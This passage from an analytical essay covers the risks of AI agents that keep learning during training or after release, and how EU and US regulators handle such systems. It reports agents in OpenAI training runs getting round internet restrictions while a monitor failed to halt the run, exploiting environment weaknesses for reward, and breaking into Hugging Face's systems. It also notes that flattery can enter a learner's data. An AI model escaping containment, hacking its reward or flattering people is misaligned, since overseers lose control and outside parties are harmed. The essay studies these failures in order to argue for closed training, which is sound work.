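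Li's theory supports the critics on the cause, because it implies that the learner is safe as long as it stays near the data it has seen. Whether this caution is a drawback depends on the task. A hospital may want a policy that stays close to what its doctors do, but a laboratory looking for a new drug needs one that goes far beyond what has been tried. Where the reward is imperfect, Li suggests choosing the data deliberately to steer the learner.

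The protection from pessimism about unfamiliar actions also weakens if the system keeps learning after release. Once a suggester tries flattery and a writer accepts it, the data includes flattery, so pessimism no longer rules it out.

### When training isn't contained

The case for training a system first and freezing it later holds only if bad attempts during training waste only computing time. That is true of backgammon, but developers now train language-model agents with tools that search the web and run programs, and these tools can affect computers elsewhere.

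In September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In arguing that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the agent couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. A human reviewer acknowledged an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

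OpenAI said that its reward already penalised this behaviour correctly. But a penalty only changes later behaviour, so an agent may do something forbidden before training can discourage it. That is acceptable in a sealed simulator, but even a perfect reward can't prevent a first attempt from reaching somebody else's computer.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an earlier training run in which OpenAI's agents increasingly exploited weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools didn't work. Some received positive rewards afterwards. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind a later incident, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

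OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

A training run with effects like these is partly online by Demski's test, even if its only purpose is to produce a finished model, because some of its outcomes matter to people outside. Freezing the weights at release does not undo harm that training has already caused. A developer who wants the safety advantages of offline optimisation therefore has to make sure the training environment is closed.

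### Rules for systems that change after release

Regulators in the European Union and the United States permit systems that learn after release but try to limit how they change. Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If such a system keeps learning in use, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. A hiring program that learned only from the people it had recommended would carry this risk, because it would get no evidence of how good the rejected applicants were.

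These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which doesn't include changes that the developer specified in advance as part of the original assessment. But Afdideh and colleagues point out that the Act has no technical definition that separates fine-tuning from other modifications. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines use a threshold of one third of the original training computation. Afdideh and colleagues cite critics who object that much smaller changes can substantially alter a model's behaviour. Each of Cursor's two-hourly updates would presumably fall far below such a threshold, however much the model changed over a year.

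The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses *predetermined change control plans*. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024, and manufacturers now use them. But Afdideh and colleagues report that audits found past and current submissions persistently lacked the technical detail outsiders need to judge a model's reliability.

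A plan for a program that detects tumours could allow monthly retraining on new scans, provided that each version finds at least as many tumours as the last on a test set never used for training. It wouldn't let the program start examining a different organ. Such a plan suits gradual changes, such as a new scanner, but it suits Behdin and colleagues' main case much less well, because they want agents to keep learning where people can't predict what the agents will need to learn.
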